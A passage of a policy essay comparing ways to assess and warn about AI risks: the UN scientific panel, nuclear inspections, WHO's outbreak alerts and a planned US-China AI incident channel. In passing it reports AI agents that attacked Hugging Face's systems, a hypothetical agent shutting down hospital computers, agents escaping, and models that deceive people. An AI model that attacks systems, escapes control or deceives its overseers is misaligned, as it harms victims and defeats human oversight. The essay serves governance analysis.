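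AI changes much faster. If its hacking ability doubles every five months, as Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate, it would grow more than 20,000-fold in six years (2^(72/5)) and about fivefold in one (2^(12/5)). The trend may not last six years, but even an annual report could be badly out of date by the time the next one appears.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly. It first met on March 3, 2026, and published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, which warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel published its first brief on September 21, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

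In the statement announcing the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions could lead to loss of control and that all three were present in the attack: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, making an AI system more competent can reduce ordinary mistakes but may make it better at pursuing a bad goal. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that uncertainty was not evidence of safety. Two months is fast enough for a strategic warning like this one, but it could not have helped Hugging Face during the attack.

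The panel's caution may limit its warnings more than its timetable does. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel includes only findings with broad scientific consensus. Yet the panel writes in its own report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The Watch Committee had similar trouble when every agency had to accept the committee's wording.

At the launch of the brief, several panel members criticized apocalyptic language. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, as saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts disagree about. The panel could report the extrapolations separately and say how many members hold each view, so governments would hear about a danger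 before everyone agreed on it.

### Nuclear inspectors and published research

The IAEA can see much more than either AI panel. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the accounts, take samples and install seals and cameras. At first they looked mainly at declared sites, and in 1991 the world learned that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons program. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Each country chooses whether to accept it. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

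The UN's AI panel has to rely on what others publish. Its brief on Hugging Face said that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. METR had already published these figures after an investigation whose scope OpenAI had limited. The panel could judge that evidence independently but could not find out what METR had not been allowed to examine.

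Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting uranium or plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a country needs 8 kilograms of separated plutonium for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month. It allows that long on the assumption that making a weapon takes time. A thief could start using a stolen AI model the same day, and the developer would still have the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Inspectors could count the specialized chips used for training, but they would need the developer's tests and logs to learn whether a model deceives people. METR saw such records at Anthropic with the company's permission, but an inspectorate would need a legal right to see them.

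In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway called for something closer to the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said they wanted to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The threshold Anthropic met in November would have been an obvious reason to convene them. The institution would also need a rule requiring developers to notify it.

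### The World Health Organization and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a duty to warn when COVID-19 appeared. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO can ask a government about reports from other sources, and its director-general can declare an emergency after consulting a committee of experts.

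On December 31, 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan, China, about pneumonia cases. They asked the Chinese government for details the next day and got an answer on January 3. WHO's expert committee met on January 22 and 23 but was divided. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on January 30 and first described the outbreak as a pandemic on March 11.

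The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reviewed these decisions. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), its report, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22, eight days before WHO declared one. The panel also thought WHO could have told governments to assume, as a precaution, that people were infecting one another. But many governments did little even after the declaration, and the panel considered February 2020 a lost month. Governments that waited until March 11 acted 41 days after WHO had raised its highest formal alarm, a delay about five times as long as WHO's own.

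The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators to the site at short notice. Governments have not gone that far. Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which explicitly gives WHO no authority to dictate national policy. Neither lets investigators enter a country without its consent. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

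The OECD could make better use of its monitor by following WHO's example. Like the OECD's monitor, WHO's software searches the news, in its case for signs of outbreaks, but WHO staff check what it finds and contact the government concerned. Nobody at the OECD has a comparable duty to call a developer or a victim. A few people on duty around the clock could make such calls. They could not compel an answer, but a refusal would be worth reporting.

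### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks but changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

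In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence. The two governments also promised to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits by November.

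Such a channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American company's agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Chinese officials might suspect American intelligence, and a quick message could explain what had happened. But Washington can send that message only if the developer has noticed the problem and told the government, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took nearly three months to tell anyone in Australia. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other.

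The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful precedent. Countries adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. The convention defines which accidents a country must report and what it must say, including the time, place and likely cause. The U.S.-China AI channel does not appear to have such rules yet. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

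Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a week earlier that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is valuable, especially because the UN panel cannot consider military AI, but it is a rule about using AI and does not oblige either country to warn the other. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

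By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Their militaries had made more visible progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes November talks on crisis communications and avoiding dangerous encounters. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Even a finished channel would work only if someone answered it. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

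### One world body or several

A single world body would give developers one place to report to and give every government the same information, which matters most to countries that cannot test models themselves. It might also reduce confusion. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel counted more than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines and found them inconsistent and rarely tested. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis and had represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes UN agencies fighting over mandates as donor funding shrinks. Creating more bodies could lead to more of these fights.

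A single world body for assessing AI risk would need evidence from American companies, and the American government rejects international authority over AI. Either the United States or China could make the body nearly useless by refusing to take part. It could also be wrong, as Israel's only national assessment office was in 1973. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that the UN assess AI broadly while a separate group of scientists studied the risks of advanced AI in more depth, which is roughly the arrangement governments now have.

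The two assessments are less independent than they look, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both rely mainly on published research. They could contain the same error, and the redundancy calculation shows how much a shared source reduces the value of a second assessment. Appointing different chairs would help somewhat, but evidence from national institutes that have tested the models themselves would help more, since it could contradict what developers publish.

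Having several bodies makes more sense for assessment than for alerts. Governments can learn from the differences between two annual reports, but an engineer who discovers at night that an agent has escaped should not have to work out which of five organizations to call. Under WHO's rules, each country has one office for urgent messages, and WHO can pass a warning on to all these offices. AI could use the same arrangement alongside the channel between Washington and Beijing, because that channel would not help a country such as Australia if an American agent broke into its systems again.
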